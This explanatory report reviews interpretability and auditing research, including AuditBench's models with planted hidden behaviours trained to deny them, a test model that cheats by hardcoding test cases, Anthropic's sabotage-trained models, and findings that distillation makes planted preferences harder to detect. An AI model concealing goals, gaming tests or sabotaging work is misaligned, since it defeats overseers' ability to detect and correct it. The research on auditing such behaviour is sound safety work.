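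The guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. (The researchers left out toxicity because none of the chatbots scored as toxic.) People expected their chatbots to be more honest, empathetic and encouraging, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Everyone guessed before seeing the chart, so the guesses show how people judge a chatbot without help. The researchers did not ask for new guesses afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart improved anyone's judgement of the traits.

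The figure of 11 also overstates the number of separate mistakes. Someone who overrates a chatbot's honesty will tend to underrate its sycophancy, and three of the eight pairs count twice in this way. The guesses rose and fell with the scores, so people had a fair idea of which chatbots would be more empathetic but misjudged by how much. Part of the gap may come from the rating scale, which offered only five steps in each direction. The scores are also imperfect. When the researchers wrote instructions for five different levels of each trait, the scores accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation for traits such as empathy, but only about 56 per cent for sycophancy and 34 per cent for hallucination.

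People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again. But they wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, against 1.58 for people without the chart, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. Those who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, because almost any sensible instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot.

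The chart worked as an auditor would want for one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritize them, and then caught it presenting false information. Another participant was simply proud that the chatbot had followed the instructions.

### More trust without better judgement

After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The chart group already gave slightly higher ratings before it saw the chart, though not significantly so, and trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other. The final trust rating was also the only significant result among seven comparisons of the groups' later answers. If the chart had no effect and the seven were independent, the chance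 of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

This possibility still matters because people use audits to decide whether to rely on a model. Suppose a hundred people each have an assistant that secretly favours one shop, and 30 of them discover the bias whether or not they see a chart. Without a chart, perhaps 20 of the other 70 would stop checking and buy what the assistant recommends. If a reassuring chart raised that number to 40, twice as many people would act on biased advice, even though the chart had not made anyone worse at detecting the bias.

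If the home user publishes her findings, she also passes her confidence on to readers who can't see how well she understood the chart. The chart is also limited to traits that somebody chose in advance, which don't include favouritism between shops. Her assistant could therefore score as honest, respectful and factual while favouring Marlow in every tie.

### A display that changes during the conversation

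The same researchers then tested whether a display helps people judge a chatbot they have talked to. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a study of 246 people that used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and six pairs of traits. Each person had two ten-minute chats, one with a helpful assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any role, in varying order. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a chart computed once from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a live version that updated after every message and included a panel showing how each trait had changed.

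Before and after each chat, people rated the chatbot on all six pairs. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the internal scores:

error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

If someone rates two traits 0.8 and −0.2, and the scores are 0.2 and −0.4, the squared differences are 0.36 and 0.04. Their average is 0.2, and the error is the square root of that, about 0.45. Talking to the chatbot moved people's ratings further from the scores. In the first chat, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot.

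In the second chat, both displays brought the ratings closer. On the main measure, which used the average score over the whole conversation, the difference from the group without a display was a modest 0.36 standard deviations. The live display beat the static chart by 0.32 on this measure, but its advantage was not significant when the researchers used scores from the start or end of the chat. Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to anticipate.

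One participant used the live display much as an auditor would. They asked the chatbot about politics and retirement savings, watched which questions changed the scores, and stopped believing that it was empathetic. Another participant had a static chart that showed mild empathy, but trusted the conversation over the chart. The chart was out of date, because the chatbot's empathy score had turned sharply negative after a question about retirement accounts.

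A third case raises a doubt about the whole result. A participant with the live display ignored it, read the chatbot's replies, found them "very kind and empathetic" and gave the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score was negative throughout, so the study counts this as a large error. But Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The participant's rating may therefore have been reasonable. The score may have detected something not visible in the text, or it may have been wrong.

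The study can't show which of these is right, because it grades participants' ratings against the same scores they saw on the display. Karny and colleagues argue that participants did not just copy the answer, since they had to judge a whole conversation rather than a single reading. That answers part of the objection, but someone who watches a marker stay on the "unempathetic" side for ten minutes needs little understanding of the chatbot to rate it unempathetic.

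The researchers checked the scores by having another model write instructions for ten levels of each trait. The scores followed the intended level closely, explaining at least 90 per cent of the variation for all six pairs. This shows that the scores respond to instructions, but not that they describe a chatbot's replies correctly. In simulated chats, messages written to make the assistant more sycophantic moved its score by only 0.06 on average, while messages written to draw out empathy moved that score by 0.66. Either the assistant resisted becoming more sycophantic or the score barely reflected the change. Independent readers could help settle the question by rating the transcripts without seeing the scores.

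The results on confidence point in the opposite direction from the first study's. Among people without a display, confidence that they could predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in it rose by 0.27. Those with a display showed no significant increase in either. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the displays reduce overconfidence. But a significant rise in one group and not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the rise in confidence was only just significant. The effect of such displays on trust therefore remains uncertain across the two studies.

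Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, an interface project with the MIT Media Lab, in October 2026. It appears to be a public version of the live display, because the same laboratory worked on both and the trial included a panel for tracking "drift". If so, the home user can see how a chatbot's traits shift as she talks to it, but she should check these readings, too, against the conversation.

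### Comparing newcomers with experts

None of these studies had newcomers and experts work on the same model. The auditing game included only researchers, the SAEfarer pilot included only PhD students who knew SAEs, and the MIT studies included only members of the public, who did not have to choose a layer, a prompt or a control. If specialists find a hidden objective and the public misjudges a chatbot's empathy, the difference may come from skill, the task, the time or the tools.

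A trial to measure the skill barrier would need two groups of newcomers who can follow a programming tutorial, like the home user, and two groups of experienced interpretability researchers. One group of each kind could only prompt the models, while the other would also have TransformerLens or nnsight, published SAEs and Neuronpedia. All four groups would get the same models, computing power and number of hours, and none would get the training data.

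The auditors would work on test models with a planted preference, so that the organisers could check their answers. Some preferences should show up in ordinary prompts and others only after an unusual trigger. Some models should have no planted preference, because otherwise an auditor who reported bias in every model would get a perfect score. The auditors should also state how confident they are in each answer, which would show whether the tools increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

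The main result would be the gap between newcomers and experts, with and without the tools. Two invented outcomes show why the organisers would need all four groups:

| Correct audits | Newcomers, prompts only | Newcomers with tools | Experts, prompts only | Experts with tools | Gap, prompts only | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 points | 10 points |
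| Outcome B | 20 per cent | 35 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 30 points | 40 points |

Interpretability libraries could help newcomers and still affect the value of expertise in either of two ways. They might replace much of the experts' advantage, or they might make expertise more valuable because experts get more out of the same software. A study of newcomers alone would show an improvement in both cases.

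A fifth group of newcomers could have the tools and a page of routine precautions. If this group did nearly as well as the experts, much of what experts know could be written down. If it did no better than the newcomers without the page, the missing skill would more likely be tacit. The organisers should also record where each failed audit went wrong, since a newcomer who can't load the model needs different help from one who loads it and accepts the first feature described as being about trust.

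Cost may be the main obstacle. Even if every audit were independent, each of the four groups would have to complete about 176 audits (roughly 700 in total) to give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the narrower gap in outcome A at the usual significance level. If each person audited four models, the trial would need 88 experienced interpretability researchers, and somewhat more in practice because audits by the same person tend to be similar. AI agents can do that many audits far more cheaply, but a tool that helps an agent may not help a person.

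## Do the tools help an AI investigator find hidden behaviour?

A person can play an auditing game only once with the same model, because afterwards she knows the answer. Because an AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier attempts, researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and compare the success rates. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as a main reason for using agents in place of people. Human auditors also differ in skill, and it is almost impossible to find enough experts for a meaningful statistical comparison.

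Anthropic's investigator agent is a language model instructed to find out what is wrong with another model. It looked for the same hidden objective as the human teams, and could chat with the test model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and often fixated on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. They found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. But they had also used this test to develop the agent, and a single test model can't show whether the same tools would help with other hidden behaviours.

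### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering every user, but others appear only in certain contexts. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

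They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They trained the others on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.

Many of these models revealed their behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this happened on about 51 per cent of test prompts for the document-trained models and 9 per cent for those trained on conversations. Auditing such easy targets would teach little, so the researchers trained the models further not to admit their behaviour. They trained half on sample answers without admissions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and the other half with a method called KTO, which also treats the original admissions as examples to avoid. The KTO models revealed their behaviour less often. Combining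 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging admissions gives 56 test models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers tested 13 configurations, with 16 runs per model:

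56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 audits

Because the tools came ready to use, Haiku did not have to place hooks, find an SAE or rent a GPU. Its failures therefore mostly reflect which queries it ran and how it interpreted the results. This makes AuditBench a fairly direct test of the judgement an investigator still needs once software has dealt with the other barriers.

The scoring was generous. Nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. Every model in AuditBench also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark did not test for false alarms on models without one. If the home user received ten such guesses about her shopping assistant, she would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

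### Better prompts helped most

With chat alone, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tools never looked at an activation:

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a prompt generator | 58.0 per cent |
| User sampling with a prompt generator | 53.2 per cent |
| Prefilling with a prompt generator | 51.6 per cent |
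| Nothing | 35.5 per cent |
| Any of these three methods without the generator | 34.5 to 35.0 per cent |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9 per cent |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text without the usual chat markers. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret goal is to". The generator is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. The agent can give it a hint about what to try.

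Nearly all the improvement came from the generator. The plain versions of these tools brought none, even though the agent could have written varied inputs for them itself. Text completion with the generator worked especially well on models trained on documents, at 86.6 per cent with SFT and 82.6 per cent with KTO. These models may have continued the raw text with more of what they had read. The gains on models trained on conversations were modest and largely disappeared with KTO.

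User sampling worked very well on the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed that affiliation in its own messages and saw that the model treated it differently. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with SFT. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

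The home user could use this method by having her assistant write a hundred opening messages from customers and looking for anything odd, such as an unusual number of people buying gifts. If she then found that the assistant favours Marlow mainly when the customer wants a gift, she would have found a trigger that her hundred ties didn't reveal. Open weights can help even an auditor who never looks at an activation, because they let her remove the chat markers and write the start of the model's answer. Ordinary chat websites don't usually allow either.

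### White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others

AuditBench included five white-box tools: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering. On average, their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the test model:

| Planting method | Training against admissions | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
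| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The white-box tools clearly helped only on the models trained on documents and with SFT, which were also the easiest to audit. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and then with KTO, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools, white-box or not, than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points. Testing only on the easiest models would have greatly overstated how much the tools help.

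The comparison is somewhat unfair to the white-box tools, because three of the five returned fixed results. The agent always received SAE features, logit-lens readouts and oracle answers for the same 50 general prompts. It could not run the SAE on a prompt of its own, ask the oracle a new question, remove a feature or subtract the original Llama's activations. The home user can do all of this with SAELens, TransformerLens and a suitable oracle. AuditBench shows that a fixed list of features is less useful than a good prompt generator, but it does not show what a skilled user could do with the whole library.

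### A case in which SAE features pointed to the answer

The features were useful for a document-trained SFT model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when someone brings up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The printout included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with the prompt-generating version of either prefilling or text completion.

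Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to show a tool making a difference, so it says little about how often that happens. If the SAE had no effect, a gap of this size in its favour would arise by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time. But the benchmark compares 12 tools with chat alone on 56 models, and

12 × 56 × 0.008 ≈ 5

so a handful of such jumps could be luck. The agent's route from the features to its questions is better evidence than the count that the SAE helped here.

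The researchers also used this test model, along with eleven others, to develop their tools. They wanted settings that worked across all twelve, so they can't have fitted the SAE tool closely to this one. Still, the home user's assistant would not have been used to develop any tool she tries, so she should expect the tool to work somewhat less well.

### What it took to make SAE output readable

The researchers used SAEs that Goodfire had published for the original Llama, much as the home user would borrow Gemma's. They recorded the 50 strongest features at every token of the 50 prompts. If a prompt averages 40 tokens, the result is

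50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 entries

which is far too much for a person to read and too noisy for an agent. They therefore added two filters. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the features' descriptions and discarded those about grammar and other low-level patterns. In the second, it scored whether the remaining features at each token shared a theme, and the software dropped every token that scored below 0.4. A token with features for regulation, government oversight and public policy would survive, while one with features for regulation, fishing and birthdays would not.

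To set the limit, they tried eleven values from 0 to 1 on the twelve development models. Another language model, which knew each hidden behaviour, judged how much of the remaining output pointed to it. They chose 0.4 because lower limits let through too much noise and higher ones removed too much evidence.

The home user can copy the filters and the number, but she can't repeat the check, because nobody can tell her what her assistant's hidden behaviour is. The second filter could also remove what she is looking for. If the preference for Marlow appeared as a single feature among unrelated ones, the features on that token would have no common theme and the filter would discard the token. Someone who already has a suspicion can skip this filter and instead keep the features that respond differently to Marlow than to another well-known shop.

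### Why useful output did not always lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output separately from the agent. For example, they asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

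Agents often neglected a tool that could have helped. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it. Text completion with the generator reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Better software can largely fix this by running the tool for the user. A newcomer might neglect a tool for the same reason: one dull result gives little hint that the fiftieth attempt would be interesting.

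Other tools led agents away from questions that would have revealed the hidden behaviour. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the test model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. As a result, they found the model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. The summaries did help agents detect a model's tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone.

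Steering towards honesty caused worse distractions because the steered models' answers often contained admissions of faults the models didn't have. The agents treated the difference between the normal and steered answers as a clue and followed it. On document-trained models with SFT, this lowered their result by 11 points compared with chat alone. If the home user steered her assistant towards honesty and it wrote that Marlow had paid for its recommendations, she would need other evidence before believing it.

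In other cases, the agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Another test model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

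This last cause is the hardest to fix with software. It is easy to check whether a feature about programming formats fits a known cheat, but much harder to think of the cheat from the feature. Of the seven steps of an audit, AuditBench's tools covered producing the readouts and often describing them, but the agents failed at forming a hypothesis.

Running the agent several times can make up for some of these failures. If it finds a behaviour in half of its runs, at least one of three runs will succeed with probability

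1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

But the three runs also produce up to 30 guesses. AuditBench's judge could check them against the known behaviour, while someone auditing a real assistant would have to test them.

### Narrow training leaves a trace

White-box tools may have done well on some test models partly because the training left unusually clear marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how clear they can be. They took 33 test models, ran each one and its original on 10,000 random web texts, and computed

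δ = average activation in the retrained model − average activation in the original

for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. The web texts had nothing to do with what the test models had learned. If training had changed the models only on relevant subjects, δ should have told the researchers very little.

Instead, δ often revealed the subject. The researchers translated it into words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One test model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope translated its δ as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by mentioning a "cozy cat coffee".

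An agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and could put five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the test models. An agent without the results managed 39 per cent, although it could use 50 prompts. On details, the first agent earned at least four points out of five for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent. Even with no prompts, the agent that had the results identified the subject for 82 per cent.

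The likely reason is overfitting. When every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its error by representing cakes whatever it is reading. In all three models that the researchers examined more closely, replacing this part of the activation with the original model's values worsened predictions on the training texts, and in two of them it improved predictions on ordinary texts.

The home user could try this in an evening, because she has both the assistant and the Gemma model behind it. Processing the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, 50,000 tokens in all, takes a little over eight minutes per model at 100 tokens per second. But the researchers found few or no traces after ordinary chat training, and weaker traces after training for a broader field. A company that trains a model to compare offers will use many products and shops, so she would probably read "price" and "delivery"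 in δ, which she could have guessed. Marlow's name would stand out only if it appeared in most of the training examples. A few hundred biased comparisons among many thousands of fair ones might leave no trace she could read.

Mixing in unrelated texts also weakened the traces in the test models. With one unrelated text for every relevant one, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. Minder and colleagues therefore advise people who build test models to mix in as much unrelated material as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

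### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

That advice may not be enough. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small test models, usually called "model organisms", to show one of three harmless behaviours, using up to seven training methods for each behaviour. The behaviours were treating false claims about baking cakes as true, mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and favouring Italian dishes whenever the subject was food. The preference for Italian food is the published example closest to the home user's problem.

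Hidden behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until all the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering and two lenses still revealed the behaviour much better in some of these models than in others. No training method consistently made behaviours the easiest to detect. The ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the source of the training data and sometimes the underlying model, but shuffling the training data made little difference.

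Adding unrelated texts had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount made the behaviour harder to detect in two, made it easier in two, and left it about as hard in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings, but the two teams used different behaviours, models and measures, so the advice may hold only for some kinds of training.

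Two methods that were more realistic than direct training usually made the behaviour harder to identify. In one, the researchers added the behaviour to the data that had originally turned the base model into a chat model, so the model learned it along with everything else. In the other, called distillation, they trained a clean model on a test model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent for the distilled ones. The figure was lowest, at 5.6 per cent, when the original test model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural texts in the model, and that these traces don't pass to a model trained only on the finished answers.

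A small company could easily train its shopping assistant on a larger model's answers, a form of distillation. If the larger model slightly preferred Marlow, the assistant could inherit that preference even if its training data contained no advertisements. These results suggest that the preference would be hard to find with white-box tools.

The strongest results in the study generally came from comparing a test model with its original. The home user can download the original of her model, an advantage that auditors of commercial models often lack. She can also try her method on the study's published test models to see whether it finds the preference for Italian food. Some of them are built on a Gemma 3 chat model with one billion parameters, which runs on an ordinary computer. SAEs are a poor place to start, because Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from them that they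 left SAEs out of the main results.

Black-box results also depend on how well a model hides its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar trial on test models with planted clinical biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often a prompting agent found it (correlation 0.79). A benchmark's success rates therefore depend partly on how thoroughly its makers trained the models not to disclose their behaviour.

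### From agents to beginners

Haiku is an imperfect substitute for a beginner. It reads thousands of lines without getting tired and knows what SAEs and reward functions are. But Anthropic reports that its own agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, and says this limits what anyone can conclude about which tools would help human auditors. AuditBench's ranking of tools is a reasonable guess about what would help the home user, but nobody has confirmed it with people.

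The home user also already suspects a particular shop, whereas AuditBench's agents had to search for any fault at all. Having a specific suspicion can matter more than knowing the trigger. When Lamerton and Roger told auditors in which situations their models' loyalty to a politician would appear, but not who the politician was, the auditors still missed it. The home user has the name, so she should have less trouble forming a hypothesis. If she asks whether anything else is wrong with her assistant, however, she will be in much the same position as the agents.

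Minder and colleagues found some evidence that tools narrow the gap between weak and strong investigators. When they repeated their trial with a weaker agent, the activation differences improved its results even more than they had improved the stronger agents' results. If the same were true of people, newcomers would benefit more than experts. But the traces in these test models were so plain that reading them took little skill, and on AuditBench's hardest models no tool gave Haiku much of an advantage.

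### Stronger agents and real assistants

Haiku 4.5 was a small model when the researchers chose it, and later agents are far more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how they packaged the tools may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably use text completion without a reminder and recognise more false admissions. The published results don't show whether this would make white-box tools more valuable, because the agent would waste less of their output, or less valuable, because it would find more with prompts alone.

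One encouraging result comes from a more realistic setting. In January 2026, Anthropic described three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. Unlike AuditBench, this test could reveal false alarms, but it covered only five models. The three sabotaging models had also not learned to hide the sabotage, so they were easier to catch than a model that slightly favours one shop.

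Real assistants can also have faults that nobody planted, and AuditBench produced one by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check 11,060 of the agents' transcripts and found that some test models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts, almost always with KTO models. An agent that reported this fault would have received no credit, because it was not the planted behaviour.

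The researchers traced the fault to a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2 per cent of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The preference for Marlow could have an equally ordinary cause, such as a batch of offers in which Marlow's name happened to be next to the best price. The home user might see the effects of such a mistake in the transcripts, as the researchers did, but the researchers could also open the training data and count the faulty examples.

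## Can ready-made pipelines and AI research agents supply the missing know-how?

So far the home user has chosen every prompt, layer and control herself. Newer software automates some of these choices. A pipeline runs a series of experiments using many settings its developers chose in advance. An AI research agent, a language model that can run code, selects experiments and writes a report on the results.

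Developers often test both pipelines and agents on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit, a set of components that produce it together. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Because the circuit has been public for years, the task is a convenient test for pipelines but a poor one for agents, which may have read about it.

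### Murano connects steps from several libraries

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a free framework that combines operations from nnterp, nnsight and SAELens. Each step reads the named results of earlier steps and stores its own. To examine feature 20,417, the home user could line up steps that load her prompts, record the activations, pass them through the SAE and steer along the feature's direction. Before each step, Murano checks that the results that step needs exist, so it stops if she tries to rank features before computing them. The check can't detect that she picked an unsuitable layer.

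The steps reduce the amount of code users write. By the developers' count, replacing the output of every attention head in turn takes 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight. They add that these counts don't measure usability, and they did not test users' speed or error rates.

They first reproduced part of Wang and colleagues' study. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt, and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". As expected, replacing the outputs of the three name movers lowered this difference the most, and replacing those of two heads that work against the right answer raised it the most.

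Other results agreed less well. Wang and colleagues had also found heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John". When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the signal from these heads, the score fell for two of the three name movers and rose slightly for the third. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages barely changed the score, from 3.484 to 3.520. A newcomer who ran only this last test might conclude that the name movers don't matter, while an experienced researcher would suspect that other heads had compensated for them, an effect Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

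The second reproduction used a direction that separates true from false statements in Llama 2 13B. Adding this direction while the model processed false statements moved its true-or-false output 88 per cent of the way to its output for true statements, compared with 85 per cent in the original study. Probe accuracy matched the original less closely, differing by 10.5 percentage points in the worst of 24 comparisons.

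Murano can therefore repeat published experiments with mostly similar results, but those studies had already supplied the prompts, layers and measures. For their third example, the developers had no published settings to copy. They steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature for California and tried three strengths. At 420, two of the answers they show contained broken or repeated bits of words, and at 2,000 all four answers became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". The home user would also have to try different strengths to find one that suits her feature.

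### CircuitKIT prepares prompts and searches for circuits

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library built on TransformerLens. CircuitKIT's licence allows free use for research and audits but forbids commercial use.

Most of CircuitKIT's search methods compare clean prompts with corrupted ones. The home user could put her offers in a spreadsheet and write a template with placeholders for the shop, price and rating. CircuitKIT fills in the template for each row and normally discards pairs whose prompts differ in token count, so she would no longer need to know that the positions in her two prompts have to line up. In a trial on harmful requests, it kept 265 of 334 pairs.

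The library can also write the corrupted prompts, for example by swapping one name for another of the same type. But if it replaced Marlow with a shop the model had never seen, she would again be measuring familiarity, even though the pair would pass the length check.

Before the search starts, CircuitKIT rates Hugging Face datasets green, yellow or red. It checks, among other things, whether each answer is a single token and whether the model answers correctly often enough. The home user's ties have no correct answer, so she would have to enter Marlow's letter as the correct one. A green rating would then mean only that the search can run on her data.

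Testing every connection between components separately would take too many runs, so the faster methods estimate the effects. They use the gradient, which is how much the score changes for a small change in an activation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

Suppose a component's output is 2 higher for Marlow than for Varden, and the gradient on the Marlow prompt is 0.3. The estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. But the gradient may differ partway between the two prompts, so EAP-IG, the method CircuitKIT recommends, averages the gradient over several points. If the gradients are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.15 and the estimate drops to 0.3.

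CircuitKIT then offers six diagnostics for the circuit. Two of them score its faithfulness with the formula for the restored share in the home user's patch, using the circuit's score in place of the patched one. The patching diagnostic gives everything outside the circuit its values from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation diagnostic sets it to zero or an average. Seth and colleagues compared six search methods on the Mary and John task. They also counted how many of 15 heads known from the literature were among each method's top 15 components:

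| Search method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The home user's clean score was 3.0 and her corrupted score −1.0. On that scale, the patching result for EAP-GP would be a score of 3.0, and the ablation result would be

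−1.0 + 0.22 × 4.0 = −0.12

One diagnostic would show the assistant's full preference for Marlow, and the other would show almost no preference between shops. CD-T's circuit did well on both diagnostics, but its main components include none of the known heads.

Seth and colleagues report several diagnostics because a single score can mislead, but the user still has to decide what to conclude when the diagnostics give conflicting results. In the trial on harmful requests, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the model's tendency to refuse under patching, but when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned towards complying. The circuit also contained 256 of the model's 364 attention heads and MLPs, which is too many for a useful explanation.

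### What InterpKit's one-line commands leave unstated

Davide Zani's *InterpKit* reduces most experiments to a single line of code. It was still in early beta when Lin and colleagues presented it in April 2026. Examples in its documentation show how easily a newcomer can run a short command and get the answer to a different question from the one they had in mind.

The command `scan` gives an overview of how a model responds to a text. In the example, GPT-2 reads "The capital of France is", and its most likely next word is "the", at 8.5 per cent. The overview therefore explains why GPT-2 would write "the". Someone who wants to know about "Paris" has to run another command and specify that word. The overview's first finding is that attention in the last layer added 204.701 to the logit of "the". This number alone doesn't show that attention affected the prediction, because adding 200 to every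 word's logit would leave the prediction unchanged, and the overview doesn't show what happened to the other words.

The example for `find_circuit` compares "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The sentences differ only in their last word, so the comparison concerns what the model does after reading "Paris" or "Rome". A newcomer would probably expect the example to find the circuit that recalls where the tower is, but to study that, she would have to change the landmark and end each sentence before the city.

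The example for `probe` trains a classifier on four short sentences and prints its accuracy. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers. With that many, a classifier can separate four sentences perfectly under almost any labelling, so high accuracy on them would be meaningless.

InterpKit supplies some know-how by warning users who forget the space before a steering word, because "love" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Its developer could anticipate that mistake because it doesn't depend on what the user wants to find out. Another toolkit, *interp-lab*, takes a criterion in plain language, ranks features by how well they track it, and grades the evidence for each claim. The home user could enter "the assistant considers the shop reliable", but she would still have to supply evidence about the features and judge whether this was the right criterion.

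### An agent that may already know the answer

A research agent can adapt its experiments to the question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component does. It could write its own prompts and use the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching through TransformerLens. In each round, it read the latest results, stated three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. An analysis took 4.5 rounds on average. GPT-5 then judged which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

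The agent's explanations were fairly close to the published ones but usually did not match them perfectly. A simpler system, in which the same model received one fixed set of results and answered in a single pass, did about as well, so the agent gained no consistent advantage from choosing its own experiments.

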